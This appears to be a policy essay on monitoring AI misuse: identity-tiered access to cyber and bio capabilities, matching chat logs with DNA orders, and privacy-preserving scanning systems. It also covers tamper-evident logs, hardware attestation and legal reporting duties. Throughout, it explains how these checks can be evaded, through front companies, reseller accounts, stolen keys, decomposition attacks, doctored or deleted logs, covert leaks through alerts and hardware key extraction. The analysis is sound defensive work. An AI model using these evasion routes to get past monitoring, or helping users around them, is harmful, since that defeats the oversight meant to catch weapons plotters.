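How much a false identity helps an attacker depends heavily on the access tier it unlocks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. A false identity would therefore add little help with such attacks unless it passed the checks for Red, where it would be very valuable.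 OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring and signed legal statements, and since September it has required individual members to log in with a physical security key.

Anthropic goes further in making a model's abilities depend on who is using it. As with version 5, the public Claude Fable 5.2 is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2, but with extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

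On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its vetting of security professionals into three tiers, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals can get Defense Access with a government ID and a description of their work. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and covers up to 75 people per organisation. These organisations need evidence such as professional accreditation or published research, and must carry out background checks. Specialized Access is for work such as testing power grids, and covers up to 25 people per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application for it with the US government. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that members of the earlier restricted programme of that name will move into this top tier.

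The programme also makes stolen keys less useful. In one case Anthropic published in September, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 members will have to use short-lived credentials instead of keys.

Anthropic normally stores members' prompts and outputs. But a customer that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero retention for internal work. Anthropic then has the customer's verified name but few of its conversations.

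### Joining AI records to DNA orders

A virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it. Making it often means ordering DNA from a company, which can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check the buyer.

American rules on screening buyers of synthetic DNA are unsettled. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with government life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records of orders, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the framework in January 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. In May 2025 he ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. In early September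 2026 the health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still listed no replacement.

The framework also let companies vouch for their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues that this left dangerous gaps and calls for outside assessors to test how well the screening works. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that sells to American customers to screen orders, with audits and simulated attacks. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

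GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* notes that many large suppliers already screen and record orders voluntarily. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, commit to keeping order records for at least eight years. The letter's signatories also want suppliers to record harmless-looking orders, because a threat may emerge only from several of them together. Chan and colleagues cite a demonstration that buyers can get around screening by ordering unregulated fragments from several suppliers and joining them into the genome of a controlled agent. This method resembles a decomposition attack on a chatbot, and the proposed remedy is also similar. Suppliers would share logs so that someone could see all the pieces.

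AI records could add evidence of a buyer's intentions to a supplier's records. Suppose a chatbot's log shows a user asking how to assemble a virus from fragments, and a supplier's log shows the same person buying a short, unremarkable piece of DNA. Separately, the chat could be a student's curiosity and the order could be for a routine experiment. Together, they suggest that the person has gone from asking about assembling a virus to acquiring material for it.

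The ten-plotter example shows how much a match might help. The AI monitor flagged nine plotters and about 10,000 innocent users, or about one plotter per 1,100 flagged users. Suppose eight of those nine plotters also placed a slightly suspicious DNA order. If only 0.1% of the innocent users had done the same, the matched list would contain eight plotters and ten innocent people. But many of the innocent users would be biologists, who both ask about viruses and buy DNA. If 5% of the innocent users had placed such an order, the list would contain 500 innocent people, and about one person in 64 would be a plotter. That share is still about 17 times higher than with the AI flags alone.

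Investigators could also match records in the other direction. If doctors found an engineered virus in patients, investigators could search suppliers' records for its sequence, find the buyer and then ask AI companies about that person. Hosts of biological design tools could make the search easier by marking the sequences their tools generate. Chan and colleagues caution that researchers have tested such watermarks only on computers, and don't yet know whether the marks are robust or whether they leave the biology intact.

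To link the AI provider's records to the DNA supplier's, someone would need a detail that appears in both. That is difficult if a scientist uses a private email address for the chatbot and the university's purchasing office orders the DNA. The AI provider may also have deleted the conversation months before the order, though it might still hold a flag or a score. A plotter with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, might leave no supplier's record, so Chan and colleagues want such machines to screen sequences and keep audit records themselves.

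### Resellers, stolen names and insiders

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. This was the largest known test of Anthropic's account checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax made more than 13 million, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

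The companies reached Claude through resellers that sold access in bulk. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the resellers replaced it. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters used most.

A plotter could also hide among a reseller's customers. If the reseller sent the plotter's 300 requests through 300 different accounts, each account would hold only one. A classifier might still flag a request, but banning that account would close only one of the reseller's 20,000, and the plotter could keep using the others.

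Anthropic nonetheless traced all three campaigns to the companies behind them by comparing internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It even linked DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. So a false name doesn't always defeat tracing, but these campaigns stood out in ways that one plotter's questions about growing cells would not. Their accounts sent near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times, and some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods.

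Identity checks would also hurt resellers more than plotters. If a verified account sold for $100 on the black market, a plotter would need only one, while a reseller would need $2 million to stock 20,000 and would have to keep replacing those that Anthropic banned. But if document checks put resellers out of business, plotters would lose an easy way to buy access without giving their name.

An attacker can also pose as an institution by setting up a front company. Anthropic asks small testing firms without formal accreditation for a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A lone attacker would struggle to produce all that, but an intelligence service with a year to prepare probably could. Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme is not a complete defence against states that set up front institutions.

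Insiders can pass identity checks under their real names. The government scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed every check described here. Only monitoring could catch such a person, and Feldman and colleagues admit that slow, careful misuse is hard to detect. Limits of 25 or 75 users per organisation mean that each has fewer people to watch, and verified names make it much easier to trace misuse to a person afterwards.

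### What banks' checks cost and catch

Feldman and colleagues model their scheme on the rules against money laundering, which require banks to identify customers, watch their transactions and report suspicious ones. They describe this as a proven model, but the published estimates of how much criminal money the rules stop are discouraging.

In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol, in a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, estimated that authorities worldwide recovered about 0.1%, or $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year. He estimated that compliance cost banks and other businesses about $300 billion,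 a hundred times the amount recovered.

These figures are rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They also leave out crimes that the checks deterred and cases that police solved with bank records. But they show that a system can miss nearly all the crime even when it identifies nearly all its customers. An AI provider that intercepted 1% of mass-casualty plots would hardly reduce the danger.

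A bank can know a customer's name without recognising a plot. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 opened American bank accounts in their own names, and no bank reported their transactions as suspicious beforehand, according to the staff of the commission that investigated the attacks. The records later helped the FBI trace the hijackers' links to each other and to the people who financed them.

Companies also don't always carry out the checks. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. In results published in 2012, 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Regulators could test AI providers the same way, by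 submitting applications with forged documents and counting how many are accepted.

Checks on access to dangerous AI could still work better than those in banking, because banks have to check almost everyone, while AI providers can focus on the much smaller group who want help with hacking or pathogens. Refusing such a person access is also useful even if nobody ever proves a crime.

### Who gets shut out

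Affiliation checks favour people at rich, established institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried most about the effect on researchers at new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in poorer countries. A good scientist at a small college in Malawi may have no grant documents and few publications, and the host may never have heard of the college.

Penalties can make this worse. If a host is penalized when a customer turns out to be dangerous, it can protect itself cheaply by refusing whole categories of customer. Banks have done this under anti-money-laundering rules. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of banking authorities said that their countries' banks were losing the foreign banking relationships they needed for international payments. The Caribbean was the most affected region.

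Independent researchers can lose access through no fault of their own. In August 2026 OpenAI corrected an error in its verification process and removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It invited them to apply again but did not guarantee them a place, and it allowed no retries or appeals for anyone who failed verification. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme try again after seven days.

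Waiting for approval also limits biologists' work. Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development, so most researchers in biology and chemistry have to use the less capable Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

Feldman and colleagues reply that institutions can sponsor visiting scholars and independent researchers, and take responsibility for them. Sponsorship helps only people who know someone at a trusted institution, however. Feldman and colleagues also argue that people with no institution have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic virus, since they would need a laboratory to test the results. This argument is fairly persuasive for biology but not for software security, where hobbyists and freelancers find many important flaws with only a laptop. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts such people individually.

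Carter and Butchello argue that managed access can widen the use of these tools. A scientist in a poor country may be unable to run a large model even if the files are free, but could use it on a host's servers at little or no cost. They also report calls for flexible criteria and for human reviewers, who can consider an unusual applicant's explanation. Carter and Butchello want research funders to help pay for the computers and staff.

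Money would not reassure everyone. One of their interviewees said some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others warned that scientists abroad might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government, which already helps decide who gets Anthropic's top tier of cyber access.

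## Can misuse be found without the provider reading its customers' data?

Verifying a customer's identity is of limited use if the provider keeps none of the customer's conversations. Software can find an attack spread over many requests only by comparing them, so someone has to store them for a while. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier store that text or let the supplier's staff read it. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with systems in which the customer can store the text, the provider's software scans it, and the provider's staff learn only that something looked wrong. These systems should work poorly when the customer is the attacker, though fairly well when the customer is the victim.

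### Clio, an earlier attempt

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without reading their chats one by one. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups that come from too few users. An analyst might learn that several thousand people wanted help with tax forms without seeing any of the forms.

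Clio also exposed a network of accounts using similar prompts to write spam designed to fool search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Spammers stand out in this kind of analysis because they produce so much, but a lone plotter would not, and the minimum group size used to protect privacy would hide that person completely. Anthropic's safety staff could use Clio with fewer restrictions, but the company excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from it, so it couldn't help with the customers who later objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule.

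### How the two new systems work

Anthropic responded to those customers in September 2026 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that once the model has answered a prompt, EFS moves the prompt and answer to the customer's own cloud storage and promptly deletes the temporary copy. The customer holds the encryption keys.

Metz reports that Anthropic's monitoring software reads the stored records in occasional 15-minute scans. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. If the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs this software and the data stays in that company's environment.

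When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" that gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. In September Anthropic described these flags as going directly to the customer. By November Anthropic was also getting an alert, though without access to the transcripts' text.

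Published accounts differ on what the customer's team can read. Abdullahi writes that the team reviews the flagged transcripts. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that EFS stores the safety records in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both could be true if the team looks up the ID numbers in the company's own logs. In that case, a company without such logs would struggle to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

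About two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing (PSP). Customers with zero retention keep the text in storage they control, and OpenAI's automated systems compare related requests. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disputes the decision can choose to share the relevant conversations.

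In another version of PSP, which OpenAI's developer guide calls Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text, but staff can't read it unless the law requires it. OpenAI reserves the right to move a zero-retention customer to this version after giving written notice. For at least some features, OpenAI may keep flagged content and only a sample of other requests, which could make patterns harder to find. If the sample were 10% and a plot were split into ten harmless-looking requests, OpenAI would keep one of them on average.

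| | Anthropic: EFS | OpenAI: PSP with zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer, for 30 days | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer controls the storage |
| What software reads it | Anthropic's monitoring software, which the cloud company runs on Bedrock and Google's cloud | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who sees a flag | The customer sees the Safety Case; Anthropic gets an alert without the text | The customer sees the full alert; OpenAI sees its category and severity |
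| Who can act | The customer investigates; Anthropic can withdraw zero retention | The customer investigates; OpenAI can act against the account |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Public beta since 23 November | Rollout began in September |

The date for PSP comes from a Russian-language news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Customers have to set up their own storage before they can use PSP with zero retention. EFS is open only to organisations Anthropic judges eligible, and support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come. Exame reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, EFS doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or Claude Managed Agents sessions. Anthropic may therefore still hold some of a customer's most sensitive material.

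Neither EFS nor PSP changes how personal accounts are handled. The consumer versions of ChatGPT never had zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so a lone plotter with a personal subscription is still using a service that keeps the text. The two systems matter for attackers who get in through a business account, whether by stealing a key, working for the company or setting up their own company.

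### "Our staff can't see it"

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that their staff can't routinely read the stored text, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that their software can, because it has to decrypt the data before scanning it. When the article was published in early September, neither company had released an independent audit of its system.

OpenAI's software can decrypt a customer's data even when the customer holds the master key, according to an OpenAI guide to customer-held keys that was written for its business workspaces and not for PSP. OpenAI's servers encrypt the data with a data key, and the customer's key service locks that data key with a master key that OpenAI never sees. When OpenAI's software needs the data, it sends a request to the key service to unlock the data key, which works only if the customer has given it permission. The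 customer can withdraw that permission at any time, but until then the software can decrypt the data.

PSP may differ in its details, but any scanner needs some permission like this, because the provider couldn't look for patterns in text that no outside software could read.

Limits on what the software can send back matter as much as limits on what it can read. Suppose each alert consists of one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels. That allows 64 possible alerts, so each carries six bits. If someone altered the scanner to leak text through false alerts, 1,000 of them would carry 750 bytes, or a little over 100 words, and the customer would probably notice so many alerts. If alerts could include free text, the same scanner could leak a whole contract in one message.

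### When the customer is the victim

Suppose a criminal steals a bank's API key and uses it to attack other companies. The bank wants to stop this as much as the provider does, and it can cancel the key without asking anyone. It also knows its own business better, so it would know that none of its staff scan networks at night, while the provider might see nothing odd in that activity.

But the bank has to notice misuse in time. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to staff the alert queue under EFS. A small firm whose security team works office hours could easily miss an attack as quick as the three-hour ShinyHunters intrusion.

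Keeping the log with the customer is also risky, because a thief who controls the customer's cloud account may be able to delete the stored conversations and alerts. The copy of the alert sent to the provider is therefore an important backup, even though it leaves out the conversation's text. The customer can reduce the risk by keeping the log in a separate account with different credentials.

A thief could also spread an attack over keys from several companies. Suppose ten firms each hold three suspicious requests, and the scanner raises an alert only at ten. If it checks each firm's storage separately, it never raises an alert, even though the firms hold 30 suspicious requests in total. Anthropic designed EFS to look across sessions and accounts, but neither company said in its announcement whether its software can compare different customers' traffic. The provider could collect a numerical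 summary of the suspicious requests from each scanner and compare them centrally. But someone can sometimes reconstruct text from such summaries, so customers would lose some of the privacy they had asked for.

A company is better placed than its AI provider to detect a rogue employee. The provider may see only the company's API key, while the company can find out who was using it. If a vaccine manufacturer's scientist asks how to make a virus spread more easily, the scientist's manager can check whether any approved project needs that information, which an outsider would have to guess.

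Managers may trust colleagues too much, and a company may prefer to dismiss someone quietly rather than tell the police about a possible weapons plot. An employee who misuses the model may even be the person who receives the alert, if they run the company's security systems. Companies divide duties to guard against this in other areas, and could do so here by sending alerts to someone who can neither use the model nor delete the log.

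### When the customer is the attacker

If the customer is a front company for a foreign weapons programme, the company stores the log and investigates its own alerts. It can report that a flagged conversation was routine vaccine research, and nobody at the provider can open the text to check. The plotters also learn from the alert that their conversation was flagged.

The provider still has its real-time classifiers, its billing and usage records, and its own copy of the alert, which the customer can't delete.

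An alert that doesn't include the flagged text is weak evidence for closing an account. Twelve severe biological alerts could come from a weapons programme or from an honest drug company with an unusual project. OpenAI's Safety Retention provision lets its staff read future flagged content from such a customer, but only after OpenAI has warned the customer in writing.

The provider could instead require a flagged customer to hand over the suspicious conversations or lose access. Suppose alerts flag one front company and 100 honest firms. Ninety of the honest firms share transcripts that clear them, and the other ten refuse because of their duties to clients. If the front company also refuses, the provider has 11 customers left to investigate or cut off, which is much easier than doing so for all 101.

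A clever front company would send a doctored transcript rather than refuse the provider's demand, so the demand works only if the provider can tell whether the customer has changed the log.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Computer scientists have long had a way to make changes to a log visible. A hash function turns any piece of text into a short value that works like a fingerprint. Each entry in the log gets a hash computed from the entry itself and the hash before it:

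h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i).

If someone alters an entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

In a toy version, the entries are numbers, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. The starting hash is 0. The table shows what happens when someone later changes the second entry from 45 to 44.

| Entry | Original number | Stored hash | Number after the edit | Hash that now fits |
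|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 44 | 28 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 26 |

An auditor who recalculates the hashes gets 28 for the second entry and 26 for the third. The stored values are 29 and 33, so the auditor knows someone has changed the log. This toy function would be useless in practice, because changing 45 to 145 leaves every hash the same. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

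The chain can't reveal requests that were never added to it. If the customer's software doesn't record the second request, the log contains 12 and 30, with hashes of 12 and 14. The hashes match the entries, so the auditor finds nothing wrong.

Someone who controls the whole log can also edit an entry and then recalculate everything after it. In the example, they would replace 29 and 33 with 28 and 26. The auditor would catch this only if someone outside the company had kept a copy of the latest hash, 33. Even then, the customer could freely rewrite anything recorded since it last sent the outsider a hash.

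An AI provider could close both gaps because every request passes through its servers. It could calculate the chain itself as it answers and keep only the latest hash for each customer, which takes 32 bytes with SHA-256, however long the log becomes. The customer would hold all the text, but a doctored or incomplete transcript would no longer match the provider's hash. The system would have to add a random number to each entry, since otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against its hash. Neither company promised such a check when it announced its system.

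The front company could still destroy the log. The provider would then know that records were missing, but couldn't reconstruct the text from 32 bytes. It could suspend the account because of the missing records, which would limit further misuse but wouldn't help investigators learn what the company had been planning.

The technology for hash-based logging is ready. Web browsers have relied for years on public hash-based logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. Amazon's CloudTrail service, which records activity in customers' cloud accounts, can produce a signed hourly summary that links to the previous one and contains the hashes of new log files.

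### Hardware that proves which program ran

A tamper-evident log shows whether someone has changed the records, but not whether the scanner reading them does only what the provider promised. To show a customer such as a bank that it does, engineers can use confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read.

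The customer checks the program through remote attestation. When the program starts, the processor calculates a hash of its code and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer verifies the signature, then compares the hash with the hash of the version it agreed to. If both checks pass, the customer's key service releases the key that decrypts the data. If someone has altered the program to copy out whole conversations, the hash is different and the data stays encrypted.

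Attestation can also protect the provider. If a scanner ran on the customer's machines, a dishonest customer could replace it with one that never raised an alert. To prevent this, the provider could refuse to answer requests until attestation showed that the customer's hardware was running the real scanner.

A matching hash identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone trustworthy still has to inspect it. If a provider published its whole misuse scanner, attackers could learn how to avoid it. The provider could instead publish only the part that controls what leaves the sealed area and keep the detection model secret inside. Customers could then confirm that the scanner sends out only a category and a severity, without learning what triggers an alert.

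*private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already use systems of this general kind to run AI models. OpenAI is testing one, called Private Inference, with a small group of companies and has not announced a date for a wider launch. It would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the model is processing them, which is much stronger protection than a promise that staff won't look.

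In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on these systems, argues that they can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are awkward because customers or their auditors have to approve the hash of each new version of the scanner, and a provider that discovers a new method of attack may want to change its scanner the same day.

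Avoiding reading customers' data is even harder during an incident. If a model is attacking a power grid, responders will want to read its instructions at once, but a system that truly keeps staff out would prevent this. If the provider builds in emergency access, customers have to trust the provider not to use it at other times.

The hardware can also be attacked. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so the risk is modest in a guarded data centre but serious if the hardware sits in the offices of a front company run by an intelligence service.

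### Signed records of what an agent did

Each time an agent uses a tool, the software that runs the agent can record the time, the agent's identity, the tool, and hashes of the command and the result, then sign the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a record is true, because someone who controls the agent's software can sign a false record or leave a command out. Investigators have better evidence if the tool receiving the commands signs its own record of the same exchange. If the agent's log lists 38 commands to a laboratory's ordering system and that system's log lists 40, someone has left two out of the agent's log. The agent's operator would need the laboratory's help to hide them.

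Digital signatures are decades old and take little computing power. It is harder to get thousands of companies to record agents' actions in a compatible format and protect their signing keys. In Ansari's ratings, discussed earlier, the keys are also the weak point when a state operates the system itself.

An attacker who runs an open-weight agent can leave its requests unsigned. DNA suppliers and cloud companies could refuse unsigned requests, but a power station can't enforce that rule on an attacker breaking into its network. It has to rely on its own server logs to show what the agent did.

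## When may or must the records be handed to the authorities?

Even a complete, tamper-proof log helps the police only if they see it. In the United States and Canada, an AI provider may usually warn the police about a suspected plotter but seldom has to. Europe, California and New York have passed laws on logs or incident reports, but these mostly concern past harm or systems other than ordinary chatbots. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting could change the law before any legislature does.

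### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out how American investigators get records from companies that carry or store people's messages. A subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, is enough for a customer's name, address and payment details. To read the messages themselves, police generally need a search warrant. If they fear a company will delete records first, they can require it to preserve them for 90 days and can renew the demand once. A company that normally deletes text after 30 days must then keep any of the requested text it has not already deleted.

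The Act also bars companies from voluntarily disclosing customers' messages, with some exceptions. One exception lets a company give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. AI providers can therefore legally pass on a warning, as de Mello Barreto notes, but have no clear obligation to do so. Because the exception depends on urgency, it fits a threat to shoot someone tomorrow better than a slow attempt to grow a pathogen.

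It isn't clear that the Act covers chatbots. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. Her finding concerns OpenAI's arguments, and another company might make better ones. If courts leave chatbots outside the Act, providers will be freer to voluntarily give conversations to the authorities, and users will have to rely on the Constitution and the provider's privacy policy for protection.

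Civil courts can also override a retention period. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September.

### Laws on logs and incidents

The EU's AI Act requires logs mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. A general chatbot isn't high-risk unless someone adapts it to one of the listed uses, so most plotters' conversations would fall outside these articles. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing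 them to no later than December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Both deadlines apply only to harm that has occurred, so they don't cover a plot that someone catches in time.

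Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to requiring companies to report plotters. Under Article 18, companies that host users' content must promptly tell the authorities if they learn of information suggesting that someone has committed or is likely to commit a crime that threatens life. It is unsettled whether a saved chatbot conversation counts as hosted content.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers events such as a catastrophe that the model helped cause, or injuries after a developer loses control of its model, so a user's request for instructions on growing anthrax would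 not normally count. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and is due to take effect in January 2027.

Under Canadian privacy law, companies "may" disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. The company decides everything else, including whether to disclose.

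| Law | What triggers it | Must a provider report a suspected plotter? |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | An emergency that threatens life or serious injury | No, but it may |
| Canadian privacy law | A risk of significant harm or of a crime | No, but it may |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Ordinary use of the system | No, it must only keep logs |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | A serious incident | No, only harm that has occurred |
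| EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life | Yes, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | A safety incident as the law defines it | Usually not |

### Two laws that Congress could copy

De Mello Barreto describes two existing American systems that could serve as models for AI. Under the first, online services that detect child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but they don't have to search for it. In an AI version, developers could report to a central body, which would warn other developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a similar rule that would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

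This model lets companies avoid reporting by not monitoring their users. If monitoring turns up 100 suspicious users a year and each report costs $20,000 in staff time and legal advice, a company that monitors spends $2 million a year on reports, while a competitor that doesn't monitor spends nothing and breaks no law. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but can't see what people send over WhatsApp because the messages are encrypted. AI providers could similarly avoid seeing what users do by moving their models onto users' own devices.

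Some evidence from psychotherapy suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take steps to protect people whom their patients threaten, and many other states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Therapists may have avoided dangerous patients or awkward questions, or patients may have stopped confiding in them. States that adopted the duty may also have differed in other ways, so I would treat the 5% more as a sign that the duty can do harm than as a reliable estimate of how much.

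The second model is mandatory record-keeping, which the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 imposes on banks. Under a similar law, an AI provider would have to keep certain records whether or not anyone had noticed anything wrong, so it couldn't avoid the duty by not looking for misuse. It could no longer offer zero data retention for anything the law covered. But if nobody has to search the records, they are mainly useful after an attack.

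Banks do have to look for suspicious activity, and American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of it in 2023. A bank can be fined for failing to file a report but risks little by filing an unnecessary one. In the earlier example of ten plotters among 100 million users, human reviewers narrowed 108 suspects down to about 12. An AI provider that faced fines for missed plotters but not for false alarms might report all 108 to the police.

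### How far the Constitution lets Congress go

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the American government, not by companies. If OpenAI chooses to scan its customers' chats and reports what it finds to the police, the scan is a private search. If a statute ordered the scan, a court might treat OpenAI as the government's agent and the scan as a warrantless search, and could exclude the evidence from a trial. De Mello Barreto explains that appeals courts have upheld the law on child abuse images because it requires companies to report the images they find but not to search for them. The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction in *United States v. Rosenow*.

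If Congress only requires companies to report the misuse they find, it gives them a reason not to look for it. Congress could instead require them to look, but that requirement would be much more vulnerable in court.

Police may need a warrant to read some of what a provider sends them, even if the provider scanned it voluntarily. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed. If judges apply the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to chatbots, police will be less likely to need a warrant for a conversation that an employee read before referring it than for one that a classifier forwarded automatically.

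Requiring companies to keep records, without requiring them to search those records, has better legal support. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records and the rules covered specific kinds of transaction. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court went further and held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily share with a bank. By that logic, police might not need a warrant for chat logs either.

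Later courts have been more protective of digital records. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit held that emails deserve more protection than ordinary business records, even when a company stores them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of records showing where someone's phone had been. De Mello Barreto draws three questions from *Carpenter*: how revealing the information is, how much it covers, and whether people can avoid its collection.

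Chat logs have a strong claim to protection on the first two questions. A location record may show that someone visited a clinic, while a chat may contain the diagnosis and what the person thinks about it. The third question is harder for users because they choose to type each message. They will have less choice, though, as AI becomes a standard part of phones and office software. De Mello Barreto concludes that blanket monitoring may be constitutionally suspect, but that narrower record-keeping might survive with stronger safeguards than bank customers have.

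American courts give foreigners abroad much less protection under the Fourth Amendment than they give people in the United States. The amendment is therefore a smaller obstacle to investigating a foreign intelligence service than to investigating a lone attacker in Ohio.

### The lawsuits and the Canadian bill

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven federal lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Teachers, students, a principal and the province of British Columbia sued in September, and the province also wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. By November there were 41 suits.

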